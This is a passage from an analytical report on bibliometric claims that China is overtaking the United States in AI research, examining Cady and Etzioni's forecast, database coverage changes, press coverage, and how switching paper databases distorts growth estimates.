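Cady and Etzioni used rough rules to identify countries. An institution counted as American if its website ended in .com or .edu, and as Chinese if the address ended in .cn or .hk or the name contained certain words, such as "China" or "Beijing". These rules credited Alibaba to the United States, as Cady and Etzioni pointed out, but fewer than 2% of Chinese papers had any .com affiliation. The rules also left out American government laboratories with .gov addresses and nonprofits with .org addresses, including the Allen Institute itself.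 Any paper in simplified Chinese counted as Chinese even if it had no usable affiliation, and no similar rule added to the American count. Overall, the rules probably favoured China.

Cady and Etzioni made the forecast by fitting a straight line to each country's share over the last five years and extending the lines until they met. In the top tenth, the two countries were only 2.5 points apart in 2018, so the lines needed only a short extension. For the top 1%, they had to extend a five-year trend by seven years.

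A forecast based on lines fitted to five yearly values depends heavily on the last value. In an invented example, the fitted lines are 14 points apart in the final year and converge by 2 points a year, so they would cross after seven years. If an error made the observed gap in the final year one point smaller, the fitted gap would be 13.4 points and the lines would converge by 2.2 points a year, so they would cross after 6.1 years, almost a year earlier.

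The last value here was also the least reliable, because the copy of the database dated from 21 February 2019. By then, papers published in 2018 had had only about two to 14 months to collect citations.

A change in coverage probably affected the trend as well. OpenAlex inherited Microsoft's records, and new papers from CNKI stopped arriving between 2014 and 2016, within the period that Cady and Etzioni used for their trend lines. As the Chinese-language papers disappeared, the most-cited tenth contained fewer papers and Chinese authors lost citations from colleagues in China. Murdick and colleagues found that China's share is usually larger when the threshold for highly cited papers is lower, so the smaller top tenth probably reduced China's share too. If so, China's rise looked slower than it was and the predicted crossing date was too late. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for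 AI papers.

The same records cast doubt on a historical claim in the forecast. Cady and Etzioni found that China passed the United States in total AI papers in 2006, after a surge that began around 2001 and peaked in 2010. They concluded that China began investing in AI research more than a decade before its 2017 national plan. CNKI supplied most of China's papers in OpenAlex for much of that period, so the surge and the peak may partly reflect what Microsoft could collect. They may also be partly real, since the 2018 AI Index, which Cady and Etzioni cite, also found a spike in Chinese output around 2009.

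By CSET's figures, China had passed the United States in the top tenth in 2016 and in the top 1% in 2018, before the forecast came out, though ETO's later figures differ on the top tenth. One reason such figures differ is that databases record different numbers of citations for the same papers. Murdick and colleagues found that the Web of Science recorded fewer citations than Microsoft Academic Graph for 75% of the AI articles in both databases. They used the highest count available for each paper and noted that using the lowest would have given different national results.

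No one can now check the 2025 date against the original data, because Microsoft's database has closed and OpenAlex has since changed its sources and labels. The forecast was right about the direction, and China has since moved ahead in several measures of highly cited work, but no source establishes whether it took the lead in the top 1% in the predicted year. Anyone who writes a forecasting question about paper counts should therefore name the database, the definition of AI and the counting rule, and say what happens if the database closes.

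Some press coverage broadened the forecast. MIT Technology Review's headline, *China may overtake the US with the best AI research*, and Scientific American's, *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?*, limited it to research, but AFP's *China is overtaking US in artificial intelligence* (2019) did not. AFP also reported that many of China's papers "were considered" medium or low quality, though Cady and Etzioni had suggested this only as a possible explanation of another study's results.

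AI Business' *China To Overtake U.S. In AI Within 5 Years* (2019) went furthest, suggesting that China would reach its goal of world leadership in AI well before 2030. The underlying forecast about papers was sound, but extending it to AI as a whole proved wrong on other evidence. In 2024, when the five years were up, American organisations produced 40 notable AI models and Chinese ones 15, according to Stanford HAI. The Next Web reported that the best American model was still ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, though by only 2.7%.

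ASPI made similar extrapolations in 2024, using trends from 2010 to 2023. It projected that China would pass the United States in the yearly number of highly cited papers in 2024 for language processing, 2025 for nuclear medicine and 2027 for genetic engineering. In the 2026 update, China led all three fields in the five-year total for 2021 to 2025. It must have led in at least one of those years to lead the total, so it passed the United States in genetic engineering at least two years earlier than projected.

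Some of that may be due to changes in the data. The United States had led in genetic engineering by 37% to 29% for 2019 to 2023, and the two periods share three years. If every year had equal weight, the balance in 2024 and 2025 would have to be at least 20 points better for China than in 2019 and 2020. ASPI refreshed its whole dataset in 2025 and plans to refine its search terms periodically. Better search terms can make each edition more accurate, but they can also make it impossible to fairly score a forecast based on an earlier edition.

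### Papers as a measure of research effort

A model of AI progress needs some measure of how much research people are doing. Paper and author counts are obvious candidates because both go back decades and cover many countries. But combining counts from two sources can make the data show growth that didn't happen.

Murdick and colleagues' figures show how large the error could be. For 2010 to 2019, they found 0.82 million AI papers in the Web of Science and 1.73 million after combining it with Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph, which is 2.1 times as many. Suppose a modeller starts with the Web of Science and later switches to the combined collection. If that ratio holds throughout, then over T years

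measured growth factor = true growth factor × 2.1^(1/T)

where the growth factor is one plus the yearly growth rate. The table assumes that the true number of papers grows by 10% a year.

| Length of the series | True growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 28% |
| 10 years | 10% | 19% |
| 20 years | 10% | 14% |

The error shrinks in a longer series but is still large after ten years. It also affects the model's estimate of how productive research is. Suppose some measure of AI performance improves by 20% a year while research effort actually grows by 10%. Each percentage point of growth in effort then corresponds to two points of progress, but using the false figure of 19% would reduce the estimate to about one.

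This spoils the forecast only if the modeller takes the future growth of effort from another source. If the modeller assumes that effort will keep growing at the same false rate of 19%, the two errors cancel and the model still predicts progress of 20% a year. But if the modeller uses, for example, a plan to increase research staff by 30% a year, the model will predict progress of about 32% when it should predict 60%.

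A change of source can also create a false decline. If a modeller used CSET's corpus from before and after it lost CNKI, China's AI research would seem to fall by about half. The world total would show a smaller drop, which readers might attribute to slower growth in the field.

The usual remedy is to count at least one year in both sources and scale the older series to match the newer one. In this example, the modeller would multiply the Web of Science figures by 2.1. This works if the ratio between the sources is stable, which the modeller can test by comparing several years. It fails when a single source's coverage changes gradually, as OpenAlex's did when it lost CNKI's records. There is then no obvious jump to correct, and the best check is to estimate growth again in a second database.

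### How the claims hold up

| Claim | Kind | Database | Gap that matters most | Likely direction of error | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NITRD: the US no longer leads in deep learning papers (2016) | Rank | Web of Science | Leading conferences | Favours China in leading research | Yes for journal articles, no for leading research |
| ASPI: China leads in highly cited machine learning papers | Rank | Web of Science | Unpublished search terms | Probably favours China | Only on a broad definition |
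| The Strategist: China leads in language processing | Rank | Web of Science | Conference proceedings | Probably favours China | Too close to call |
| The Strategist: high risk of a Chinese monopoly in machine learning | Overall strength | Web of Science | Products and unpublished research | Probably favours China | Not from papers alone |
| Times Higher Education: China matched the US, UK and EU combined in 2024 | Size of lead | Dimensions | Chinese-language journals | Too low for China | Roughly, since the AI Index gives a similar result |
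| The Next Web: China has 23.2% of AI publications | Size of share | OpenAlex | Missing countries | Too low for China | No, the known-country share is about 29% |
| Xinhua: China leads in AI publications and citations | Rank | OpenAlex | Missing countries, home citations | Mixed | Yes |
| Cady and Etzioni: China passed the US in total papers in 2006 | Date | Microsoft Academic Graph | Uneven supply of CNKI papers | Unclear | No, Web of Science journals give 2011 |
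| Cady and Etzioni: China passes the US in the top 1% in 2025 | Date | Microsoft Academic Graph | Definition of AI, citation data | Too late, by CSET's figures | The direction does, the date does not |
| AI Business: China overtakes the US in AI within five years | Overall strength | Microsoft Academic Graph | Evidence about models and companies | Too early | No |
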